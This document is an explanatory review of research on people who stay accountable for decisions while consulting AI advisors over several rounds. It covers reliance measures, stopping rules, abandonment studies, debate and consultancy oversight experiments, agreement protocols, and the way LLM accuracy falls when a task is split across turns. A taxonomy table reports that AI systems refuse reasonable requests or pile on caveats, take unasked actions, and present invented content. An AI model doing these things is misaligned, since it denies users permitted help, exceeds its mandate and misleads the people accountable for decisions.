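# Sustained human engagement with AI advisors when the human is accountable for the decision

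## The setting: a person who consults an AI and answers for the result

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives answers, evidence or estimates and a person makes the decision. People now work this way in medical triage, legal research, lending and personal finance. The person holds final accountability, which means she must answer for the decision and bear its consequences, whoever advised it. Earlier AI advisors mostly gave one answer per case. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to reply in ordinary language, have turned the advice into a conversation. Each round of the conversation is one contribution by the person followed by one reply from the AI on the same problem. Researchers study what makes a person start, continue and stop, and whether these conversations improve the decision.

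In an invented case, an internist sees a 60-year-old man with three weeks of low fever, fatigue and weight loss, and suspects lymphoma. She types a summary into a chatbot and asks what else it could be. The reply lists tuberculosis, lymphoma and endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. She objects that she heard no murmur. The chatbot replies that some patients with endocarditis have none, and asks about recent dental work. He had a tooth removed last month. After a third exchange, about blood cultures, she enters "suspected endocarditis" in the record and signs it, and she is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong.

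Clinicians often state and defend their own reasoning to chatbots over several turns, according to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Their approaches differ a good deal. For *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 American physicians who had worked through mock cases with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some pasted in the whole case, some pasted only sections, some wrote their own summary, and some typed short queries as they would into a search engine. One physician wrote summaries because pasting felt too much like outsourcing the thinking. Another already had an answer and only wanted to see whether the data supported it.

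An AI can do much more of the work while a person remains accountable for the decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system called g-AMIE that takes the patient's history by itself, gives no individual medical advice, and sends its assessment to a primary care physician, who "retains accountability of the clinical decision".

### Four choices and a design question

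Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, point out that the person decides whether to consult the AI, how long to continue, how much to trust its replies, and when to leave altogether.

Some people don't consult an AI advisor even in studies designed to test its use. Siden and colleagues examined chat logs from two randomized trials in which physicians had access to GPT-4. On each of four of the six diagnostic cases, one or two participants never started a conversation with it. On each of the five management cases, which asked about treatment and next steps, between two and five participants did not use it. The interviews suggest that this was because physicians found its management answers too broad and relied on their own experience instead.

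How long a person keeps consulting the AI depends on her rule, explicit or not, for when to stop and decide. Noorani and colleagues treat the number of rounds on a problem as her choice and assume nothing about how she makes it. Trust is an attitude, which she can adjust without typing anything. People stop for opposite reasons. The internist left because she had what she needed. One physician in the interviews tried a few generic questions, got replies too vague to help, and did not know how to ask for anything better. A log of either exchange might show only that it ended after three rounds.

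These choices lead Noorani and colleagues to ask how to design the interaction so that an accountable person has reason to engage in it at all. Older theory mostly dealt with a different question. In agreement protocols, which go back to Robert Aumann's 1976 work, two parties exchange beliefs until they reach consensus, and neither has more authority or more to lose than the other. The internist and her chatbot are not equal in these ways.

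Noorani and colleagues propose two minimal requirements instead. First, the AI should keep any correct answer the person already has. If endocarditis is on her list of candidates, it should stay on the AI's list; they call dropping it counterfactual harm. Second, the AI should supply the right answer when she has missed it, which they call complementarity. They enforce both requirements as limits on long-run error rates, using an algorithm that adjusts which candidates the AI shows.

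A sensible person would plausibly want both guarantees from an advisor, but the study does not show whether having them makes her come back. Its crowd workers followed a fixed script of two rounds per problem, so they could not stay or leave to show that the guarantees mattered. A clinician also decides whether to ask again while working on a single case, where an error rate that holds over many cases is hard to see.

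"Incentive" has two meanings in this literature. Noorani and colleagues use it to mean that the exchange must be worthwhile for the person because it improves a decision she has to answer for. It can also mean pay for effort. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's advice, and paid them 50 cents for each correct decision. In one condition a wrong decision also cost them 80 cents, and in another they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

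None of these payments changed the advice. Money may lead a person to study a list of diagnoses more closely or to rush past it, but it will not add a missing diagnosis. Improving the list also doesn't give a busy clinician time to read it. A hospital whose doctors ignore a good advisor has a different problem from one whose doctors have correctly noticed that the advisor is useless, and a bonus for using the advisor would make the second hospital worse. Noorani and colleagues also distinguish their question from "incentivized exploration", in which a system reveals or withholds information to steer people towards particular options.

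### The judge-advisor design

To find out how advice affected a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The usual method comes from research on advice between humans, and Haduong and Smith credit it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The person responsible for the final decision, called the "judge", first answers on her own, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. If her final answer matches the AI's, the first answer shows whether she changed her mind after seeing the advice or already agreed with it.

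Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design. Clinical researchers use it too. In one arm of *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made an independent diagnosis before they reviewed the AI's suggestions, while in the other they used the AI as they reasoned.

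Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design. Both apply only to cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice: the number corrected, divided by the number of wrong first answers that met right advice.
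- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice: the number kept, divided by the number of right first answers that met wrong advice.

Suppose the internist answers the same yes-or-no question, whether a patient has endocarditis, for ten invented patients.

| Cases | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
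| 1, 2 | wrong | right | right | raise RAIR |
| 3, 4 | wrong | right | wrong | lower RAIR |
| 5, 6 | right | wrong | right | raise RSR |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | lowers RSR |
| 8, 9 | right | right | right | none |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | none |

In four cases, her first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. She corrected her answer in two of them, so her RAIR is 2/4, or 50%. In three other cases, her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. She kept her answer in two of those, so her RSR is 2/3, or about 67%.

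The clinician started with five right answers and finished with six. The AI was also right in six cases, so she would have scored the same by copying it every time, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish her from someone who always copies the AI. If she had ignored it throughout, she would have stayed at five, with a RAIR of zero and an RSR of 100%. She would have reached nine if she had told right advice from wrong in every disagreement. Another common measure, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Hers is 3/7, which counts two corrections and one mistake alike.

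The results of Schemmer and colleagues show why the two measures need to be read together. They had 200 people recruited online judge 16 hotel reviews each, with advice designed to be right exactly half the time. Among those who saw the bare advice, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, which means that participants switched in about 30% of cases when the advice was right and about 28% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like a habit of keeping one's first answer.

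When the AI explained its verdict by highlighting the words that had driven it, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 39% of cases when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong. They showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the rise in switching to correct advice (RAIR) was only just statistically significant, and people with the AI's help still did not do significantly better than people alone.

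Cases 8 to 10 count towards neither measure because, when both parties start with the same answer, nobody can observe whose judgement the person relied on. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures in the same way. This choice is disputable, and ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis follow an older approach, which would count case 10 as over-reliance because the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues object that it matters, especially ethically, whether the AI led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong without it.

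That seems right for a single piece of advice, but it fits a conversation less well. If the AI confirms a mistake in the first round, the conversation may end when further rounds would have caught it. If both parties start out wrong and reach the right answer together, Schemmer and colleagues class the result as collaboration and leave it out, although it is one of the better reasons for having several rounds. The advice may also change during the conversation, since what the clinician types can steer the AI's next recommendation.

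In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so much of the evidence on accountable decision-makers comes from people with a few cents at stake. About half of the studies acknowledge their choice of participants as a limitation.

### Engagement, reliance and time spent

Engagement means actively using the advisor by consulting it, examining its replies, and continuing while that is worthwhile. Reliance means acting on its answer. An internist who questions a chatbot for three rounds and then keeps an original diagnosis of lymphoma has engaged with the chatbot without relying on it. A colleague who copies the first line of its first reply has relied on it while hardly engaging.

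Trust is separate from both. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank advisor but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Their data are consistent with this distinction. People who saw explanations accepted correct advice more often, yet their average trust in the AI was almost the same as the other group's (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

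In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured engagement and reliance separately. They measured engagement by asking participants how far they agreed with the statement "I am engaged in the decision-making task with the AI model". They measured reliance by counting how often participants switched to the AI's answer, and how often they ended up wrong after correct or incorrect advice. One version of the AI gave evidence for and against every option without recommending any, so participants had plenty to examine but no answer to copy. Self-rating is a weak measure of engagement because someone can feel engaged while agreeing with everything on the screen.

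Time spent is the easiest of these things to record and the hardest to interpret. In the experiment behind *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with an AI's help under two workflows, one showing the AI's results before they made a provisional judgement and the other after. They spent a comparable amount of time in each, but Noorani and colleagues, discussing the experiment, note that the order significantly changed how often the radiologists agreed with the AI. Measuring time alone would have missed this difference. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but they gained only marginally from it because they relied too much on its wrong advice.

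More time sometimes goes with better work. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two trials, apparently the source of Siden and colleagues' logs. In the first, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second, 92 physicians worked on management cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Because the trial assigned access to GPT-4 but not time per case, its results can't show whether the extra time produced the gain.

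Usage logs from ordinary work are even harder to interpret. Difficult cases probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would make long conversations look harmful even where they help. People may also keep typing because the replies are poor. Two of the physicians Siden and colleagues interviewed struggled to find a question that would get a relevant answer. The researchers had expected physicians who entered more of the case to score higher, but found that none of the four styles did better than the others.

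In the ten-patient example, the internist might settle case 5 in one minute by glancing at the wrong advice and rejecting it. In case 7, she might argue with the chatbot for 15 minutes, give way, and sign the wrong diagnosis. Case 7 would count as her most engaged work if engagement were measured by minutes or by rounds of conversation.

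## How a person decides whether to ask for another round

As a basic rule, another round with an AI advisor is worthwhile as long as the expected fall in the chance of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, outweighs the burden of the round, which is mostly the time it takes. The loss is whatever the accountable person would suffer for being wrong, such as a docked payment or a lawsuit.

### A worked example

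Suppose a worker has to decide whether a hotel review is fake, and she is 70% sure it is. She can ask an AI advisor that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of hers. After seeing its answer, she will choose whichever verdict is then more probable.

- The advisor answers "fake" with probability (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.62. The review really is fake in 0.56 of that 0.62, so she is now about 90% sure and keeps her verdict.
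- The advisor answers "genuine" with probability (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38. The review really is genuine in 0.24 of that 0.38, or about 63%, so she switches.

She ends up right with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, which is ten points better than if she had not asked.

Suppose a person's time is worth $12 an hour and another one-minute round would make her ten percentage points more likely to be right. The round costs her 20 cents, so she breaks even when an error costs $2. She should ask if an error costs $10, since the round is then worth $1, and decide alone if an error costs $1, since it is then worth only 10 cents. Stakes in experiments can fall below the break-even point. When Haduong and Smith fined crowd workers for mistakes, the difference between a right and a wrong answer was $1.30.

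The worker ends up with the advisor's answer in both cases, so one round raises her accuracy only to the advisor's level. Her gain is the advisor's accuracy minus her own confidence. Someone who is already 85% sure gains nothing from a single answer that is right 80% of the time, because she would keep her verdict whatever the answer was.

The worker is also in this position once the advisor has agreed with her. She is 90% sure, and if a second independent answer disagreed, she would only fall back to 70% and still choose "fake". No answer in the next round would change her decision, so that round is worth nothing to her, however serious an error would be. If the advisor instead disagrees in the first round, she leans only slightly towards "genuine", and the next answer is worth more than the first one was.

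| Answers so far | Favoured verdict | Chance of being right now | After one more answer | Value if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fake | 70% | 80% | $1.00 |
| one agreement | fake | 90% | 90% | nothing |
| one disagreement | genuine | 63% | 80% | $1.68 |

Looking only one round ahead can make her stop too soon. After an agreement, two disagreements in a row would make her switch. Being willing to ask for up to two more rounds raises her chance of being right from 90.3% to 92.9%, which is worth 26 cents when an error costs $10. Two rounds would cost 40 cents, but she needs the second only if the first brings a disagreement, which happens about a quarter of the time. The expected cost is therefore 25 cents, so the plan leaves her ahead by less than a cent on average.

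The case for asking is much stronger if she looks more than one round ahead. If an error costs $10 and she can get as many independent answers as she wants, her best plan is to continue until she is about 97% sure of either verdict, which takes 3.6 rounds on average. Errors and time together cost her about $1.01 per review under this plan, compared with $2.20 if she always stops after one round and $3.00 if she never asks. If an error costs $1, she should still not ask.

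This plan is an example of sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for wartime quality control. An inspector using Wald's method decides after each item whether to check another. He calculates how much more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good, and stops when that ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. The worker does the same with her odds, which start at 7 to 3 in favour of "fake". Each "fake" from the advisor multiplies them by four, and each "genuine" divides them by four.

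In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of an answer, calculated before the answer is received. Information that could not change the decision has zero value. The 3.6 rounds are a best case, because successive replies from one chatbot tend to share the same mistakes and so add less than independent answers would.

### Patience as a budget

Designers of digital assistants such as Alexa have modelled leaving differently. In *DEUS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2021) assume that a person sets aside a "patience budget" before starting a task, and a larger one for harder tasks. Every turn uses some of it. She leaves when the assistant completes the task or her patience runs out.

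Nobody can observe the budget or the cost of a turn, so Li and colleagues infer both from finished dialogues. The budget minus the total cost of the turns must be zero or more if the dialogue succeeded, and below zero if it failed. In both cases, the person must have had some budget left one turn before the end, or they would have quit earlier. Li and colleagues train neural networks to estimate budgets and turn costs that violate these conditions as little as possible.

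In the simulations, the budget is the number of details in the request plus the number of services involved. Each reply uses one unit, plus one for every detail it gives or asks for. A tourist who wants three details about a restaurant and three about a taxi therefore starts with a budget of eight. Suppose she gets two replies with two details each. They use six units, leaving two, so under the basic model she continues.

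In a second version of the model, she looks ahead. Suppose those two replies dealt only with the restaurant, which she had expected to take four units. They took six, one and a half times what she had planned, so she now expects the taxi to take six as well. She has only two left, so she leaves at once.

The basic budget conflicts with the rule in the worked example, where time already spent is irrelevant. A person who has nearly run out of patience should still ask again if the next reply will probably settle the matter. The forward-looking version is closer to that rule, because the tourist uses past replies only to predict future ones and to see how much of her budget is left.

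Both versions leave out doubt about whether the answer is correct. The tourist knows when she has a taxi, but an internist doesn't know whether her diagnosis is right when she has to decide whether to stop.

Li and colleagues also assume that people have a budget. They programmed their simulated users to leave when it ran out, so the simulations can test whether the method recovers a budget but not whether real people have one.

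### Why people leave

Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Give Up Now?*, watched 26 people, mostly students but including five professional developers, use ChatGPT to build a website. Seventeen of them abandoned ChatGPT. Unhelpful replies multiplied the odds of abandoning it by 11, which would raise a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to 55% (odds of 11 to 9).

This fits the rule well. A bad reply wastes time and is also evidence about how accurate the advisor is. If the worker judging hotel reviews lowers her estimate of the advisor's accuracy from 80% to 70%, its next answer is no longer worth anything to her.

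The patience budget fits the evidence less well. Tie and colleagues found that each additional prompt was associated with a 17% lower probability of abandonment, whereas people using up a fixed budget should become more likely to leave with each prompt. The finding doesn't rule out a budget, because people who gave up early had no chance to write many prompts, and the most patient people probably wrote the most.

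Some participants compared the next prompt with doing the work themselves. After ChatGPT put a page footer in the wrong place, one said editing by hand would be better than prompting. The worked example omits this comparison because its worker can only ask the advisor or decide. An internist can also phone a colleague or order a blood test, so another round with the chatbot has to be better than those options too. She may therefore stop consulting the AI long before she finishes investigating.

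The largest collection of reasons for ending a conversation is in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The team gathered 33,033 public logs from the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly of people working with AI coding tools, and kept 16,077 after removing unusable logs and those with fewer than 2 or more than 50 turns. From these dialogues, a language model proposed 61 reasons for ending them, which two researchers merged into eight types.

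| Type | How the conversation ends |
|---|---|
| Normal completion | The user has what she wanted |
| Forgetting | The AI loses track of earlier instructions or context |
| Technical failure | The output does not work or is incomplete |
| Misinterpretation | The AI misunderstands what the user meant |
| Expectation mismatch | The output is plausible but does not fit how the user works |
| Unsolicited action | The AI does things the user did not ask for |
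| Refusal | The AI declines a reasonable request, or asks too many questions and adds too many caveats |
| Hallucination | The AI presents false or invented content as fact |

Jeong and colleagues don't report how often each of these types occurs, so the table can't show whether people leave more often because they are satisfied or because the AI has failed them. For a later experiment, they chose to sample 100 dialogues from each of seven types and 35 from the eighth, so those numbers don't show how common each type is either.

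The reasons are also guesses, because nobody asked the users why they stopped. "Normal completion" presumably includes people who left content with a wrong answer, since a satisfied user's log looks much the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Leaving content with a wrong answer is the most dangerous way to stop for someone who is accountable for the decision.

Seven of the eight types are failures by the AI. Jeong and colleagues have a ninth category, "unknown", for endings unrelated to the AI's behaviour, but they excluded it from their experiment. A person who was tired or called away would belong there. The taxonomy can therefore help designers learn which faults drive people away, but it can't show how often people leave for other reasons.

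Reading a conversation is a poor way to predict when it will end. Jeong and colleagues showed language models 735 real dialogues, one turn at a time, and asked them to act as the user and choose whether to continue. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly picked the real user's exit turn only 10.7% of the time. It also predicted an early exit slightly more often in conversations that ended normally (64.5%) than in those that ended in failure (58.6%). Simulated users are an inexpensive way to test advisors, but these results are a good reason not to use them to study when people stop.

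### Experiments with a price on length

Testing the rule directly requires people who can stop when they like and who lose something with each round. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to learn whether a person can get the truth out of experts whose work she can't check.

Each judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story she was not allowed to read. In "consultancy" she questioned one expert, who had read the story and had to defend an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. In "debate" two experts defended opposite answers. In both formats, the experts could reveal short quotations from the story. In some sessions the experts were people, mostly competitive debaters, and in others they were GPT-4.

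After every round, the judge stated how probable she thought each answer was and chose whether to continue. Her score was

log₂(probability she gave to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times she continued).

A judge who continued twice and assigned 80% probability to the correct answer scored −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. The penalty for each round was 0.05 points, about what she would gain by raising that probability from 80% to 83%. Michael and colleagues ranked the judges on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour regardless of score, so a judge lost no money by continuing.

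This score rewards the judge both for choosing correctly and for being correctly confident. In the worked example, a second answer is worth nothing after an agreement because it can't change the verdict. Under the judges' score, the same answer would be worth about 0.10 points, twice the points deducted for requesting it, because it would still help the worker judge how sure to be. Someone who only has to choose should therefore sometimes stop sooner than someone who must also state her confidence as a number.

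| Setting | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between AIs | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

A judge who entered 50% for each answer and stopped before hearing anything would have scored −1. In three of the four settings, the average judge scored lower than that. Consultancy, with people or with GPT-4, moved judges towards the truth by an average of only 0.01 points per round, and each round carried a penalty of 0.05.

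Michael and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the penalty for length, but that can't explain all of it. The penalty for four rounds is at most about 0.2 points, and without it the average score in consultancy with a person would still have been about −1.04. Confident mistakes probably account for much of the rest, since a judge who assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer loses more than four points.

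The consultations were still of some use. Judges started near 50% and ended up right in 74% to 84% of cases. If only the final choice had counted, they would have gained a lot by asking. Whether they talked for too long depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether a confident mistake does more harm than a hesitant one.

In other cases judges seem to have stopped too early. Michael and colleagues found that, of the debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, 25% had stopped after a single round, before either expert could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate as soon as she changed her mind. As in the worked example, an answer that makes a person switch usually leaves her only slightly in favour of her new verdict, which is when another round is most useful.

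These shares come from roughly two dozen mistaken debates, so 25% is about six cases. Michael and colleagues also do not report how many correct verdicts came after one round, so readers can't tell whether stopping early caused the mistakes. Other factors may also have contributed to the differences between settings, because the researchers added consultancy four months into a seven-month study and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

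Michael and colleagues suggest either making judges wait one more round after the first round or a change of mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more. A higher reward would increase the loss the rule assigns to an error and still let judges choose when to stop. A compulsory round would remove that choice at the points where people seem to choose badly, but it would also waste the time of judges who had good reason to stop.

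Later studies in this line have mostly removed the choice of whether to continue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) fixed the length at three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped too early. When language models judged up to six rounds, accuracy peaked after one or two rounds of debate but kept rising in consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) borrows the consultancy design but doesn't let the judge question the expert. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses language models as judges. Debate made them more accurate than consultancy did on three of five pairings of models, but this result doesn't show when a person would stop.

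### Where the rule breaks down

To apply the rule, a person needs to know how likely the next reply is to be right and how much it depends on the previous ones. The example gave the hotel worker these numbers. One of Tie and colleagues' participants, who kept rewording a prompt and getting the same result, said, "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT." A better prompt may be well worth another minute if the prompts are at fault, but if ChatGPT is at fault, another minute will produce the same result. When Tie and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-5.1, a newer model, failing to respond to a changed prompt was the most frequent failure they recorded.

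Overconfidence makes people stop early even when they know how good the advisor is. In the debates between people, judges who claimed to be at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Suppose such a judge could get one more answer from an advisor that is right 92% of the time. If she applies the rule using her own estimate of her accuracy, she will stop, because she believes she is already more reliable than the advisor. But the advisor's answer would raise her accuracy by four percentage points. If an error costs $10, that gain is worth 40 cents, twice the price of a one-minute round.

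Agreement from an advisor can quickly produce this kind of confidence. The worker was right to move from 70% to 90% because the advisor's answer was independent of hers. If the chatbot had only repeated the opinion she typed in, she should have stayed at 70%, but she would still have stopped asking because she believed she had checked.

Fatigue is different because it can be a good reason to stop. Another round takes more effort for a clinician late in a night shift, and the rule allows for this by giving that effort more weight. Long replies have a similar effect. One of Tie and colleagues' participants wanted to give up when they had to search through the code for the places that needed changing. Stopping becomes a mistake when the person takes her wish to be finished as a sign that the answer is good enough. Her attention may also fade several rounds before she stops, so that she spends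 time on replies she hardly reads.

The rule also assumes that all errors are equally serious. An accountable person may expect more blame for overruling a correct AI than for following a wrong one, and she may then stop asking for more rounds as soon as she and the AI agree.

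## What further rounds do to the decision

A person who stops as soon as the AI agrees with her treats agreement as a sign of truth, which has some support in theory. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same beliefs and revise them exactly as probability theory requires, their estimates must be equal once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. This holds even if they have seen different evidence.

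Aumann's theorem leaves open how long agreement takes. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people who share starting beliefs, update them exactly and take turns stating their estimates almost always come close to agreement within a limited number of messages, however complicated the evidence. A clinician and a chatbot don't share starting beliefs, and neither can update exactly, so Collina and colleagues replace these assumptions with a weaker one that researchers can check against outcomes.

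### How two calibrated parties converge

In one protocol, the AI states a probability, for example that a patient has endocarditis. An internist replies with her own, and they alternate until two successive probabilities differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε. She notices things the AI can't take in, such as how the patient reacts to touch, while the AI has learned from far more patients than she will ever see. Neither has to describe any evidence. Once they agree, they learn the true answer and the next case begins.

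Each side must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. Of the patients for whom the chatbot said 30% and the internist then answered 60%, for example, 60% must turn out to have endocarditis. The same match must hold for every other pair of numbers at every stage of the conversation, including when the chatbot answers the internist.

This condition makes each disagreement useful. Suppose there are 100 patients for whom the chatbot said 30% and the internist said 60%, and 60 of them have the disease. The average squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions are from the truth, is 0.33 for the chatbot's number and 0.24 for hers. The improvement of 0.09 equals the square of the difference between the two numbers, as it always does when the second speaker is calibrated. So wherever the two still differ by more than ε, the latest message has cut the error by at least ε².

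As long as more than a share δ of the cases remain unsettled, each message lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least ε²δ. Squared error can't fall below zero, so all but a share δ of the cases must reach agreement within 1/(ε²δ) messages. With a tolerance ε of ten percentage points and agreement required in 90% of cases (δ = 0.1), the limit is 1,000 messages, or 500 rounds.

No clinician would go through that, although it is a worst case and real exchanges could settle much sooner. The guarantee also requires a very long run of cases. This number grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³) even when agreement is guaranteed only within twice that limit, which in this example means a billion cases before any constant factor.

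A doctor may also prefer not to state probabilities. In another version of the protocol, each side names the action it considers best, such as a test or a treatment, using the doctor's scale of how good each result would be. They stop when each rates the other's proposal within ε of its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) messages, or 100 if ε and δ are again both 0.1.

In both versions, longer conversations end in correspondingly better predictions or decisions. This is encouraging for further rounds, but the result requires the person to be calibrated at every turn. The debate judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, so they would not meet that condition.

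### Agreement is not correctness

Two parties can meet every condition of the protocol and still agree on a useless answer. Suppose a drug harms patients who carry exactly one of two genetic markers, and half of all patients carry each marker, independently of the other. The internist has the patient's result for one marker and the chatbot has the result for the other. Either result alone puts the chance of harm at 50%, so they agree at once and stop. If they had exchanged results, they would have known for certain whether the drug would harm the patient. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give this example in abstract form in *Collaborative Prediction* and note that theorists have known of the problem since 1982.

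Collina and colleagues also work out when agreement does pool what the two sides know. Roughly, the condition is that whenever the combined evidence would beat a constant guess, one side's evidence alone must beat it too, if only slightly. A fever and a heart murmur plausibly meet this condition, because each makes endocarditis more likely by itself. The two markers fail it, because each is meaningless without the other. For ideal reasoners who share a starting point, they prove that agreement is at least as accurate as the best formula that adds up weighted findings from both sides. But the agreed answer can miss whatever depends on how the findings combine.

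An ordinary conversation can do better than this because the parties can share the findings themselves. When the chatbot asked about dental work, the internist supplied a fact that her probability estimates would not have conveyed. This works only if the AI asks the right question or she knows what to mention.

The protocols hold both sides to the same condition because they measure success by the accuracy of the final prediction, which doesn't depend on who is accountable for it. Even the version with actions, which uses the doctor's values, gives her no more say than the AI. Yet only she spends time on each message and signs the decision. She may have good reason to leave while they still disagree, for instance because she trusts what she felt when she examined the patient. Noorani and colleagues want the AI to be harmless and helpful whether or not the two ever agree. They ask the person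 only for a list of candidate answers and assume nothing about how she revises it.

### Asking the same model again

The worked example about hotel reviews treated each answer as independent, but one chatbot's replies come from the same training and the same conversation. After her advisor has disagreed with her, the worker is 63% sure that the review is genuine. An independent second answer would raise her chance of being right by 17 percentage points. If half the time the second reply just repeats the first, whatever the truth, the gain halves. If it does so nine times in ten, the gain is 1.7 points, which is worth 17 cents when an error costs $10. The round costs 20 cents.

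She does even worse if she mistakes a repetition for new evidence. Two independent answers of "genuine" would justify 87% confidence, but if the second only repeats the first, she should stay at 63%.

A second question to the same chatbot is most useful when it adds new information, such as a test result or a document the user can check. Asking "Are you sure?" adds none, so a changed reply may only reflect the user's doubt.

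### When a task is spread over several turns

Models tend to build on what they have already written, which can make them perform worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks with known solutions or scoring methods, such as writing database queries and solving school arithmetic problems. They split each instruction into pieces and had a language model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per turn. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named the study one of its outstanding papers.

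In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to have 60. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that answers too early will answer three hours and then have to correct that to five.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the models received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when the same pieces arrived as a list in a single message.

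The models mostly became less reliable rather than less able. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The person accountable for a decision usually has one conversation per case and can't tell whether it is a good run.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to several model behaviors. Models give full answers before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on those answers after the facts arrive. They give too much weight to the first and last turns, and their long replies introduce more assumptions. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others.

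A real user might have stopped the model at "three hours" and pointed out that it had forgotten the melting. The simulated user only supplied the next piece of information, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well an attentive person could correct the model's mistakes. In other ways, the setup made success easier. The simulated user eventually supplied every necessary fact, and a conversation ended in success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, whereas an internist doesn't get a signal when the chatbot is right.

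Splitting a task into two parts was enough to cause the problem in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The internist split her task in the same way when she typed a summary first and added the tooth extraction later.

### Newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy, but less than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found drops of up to 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

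Li, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 14 points out of 100 when the task came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions, yet it lost more than Luna, so a benchmark that asks each question in one message is a poor guide to which model to consult over several rounds. Scores hardly fell for summaries of long documents but fell a lot for database queries and calls to other software.

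Access to documents doesn't remove the loss either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every retrieval method still did worse on average when the question came in pieces, partly because splitting the question changed which documents the method retrieved.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants keep using the right earlier evidence as a conversation changes, and its results are more encouraging. GPT-5 did so at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases and was nearly stable overall, while smaller open models deteriorated far more. Finding something said earlier may be easier than solving a problem whose parts arrive one by one.

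*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up. A patient who checked the first answer and found it good would have had little warning that later answers tended to be worse. Some of the fall may be because follow-ups can be harder than opening questions. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same task in a single turn and across several turns.

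### Starting again

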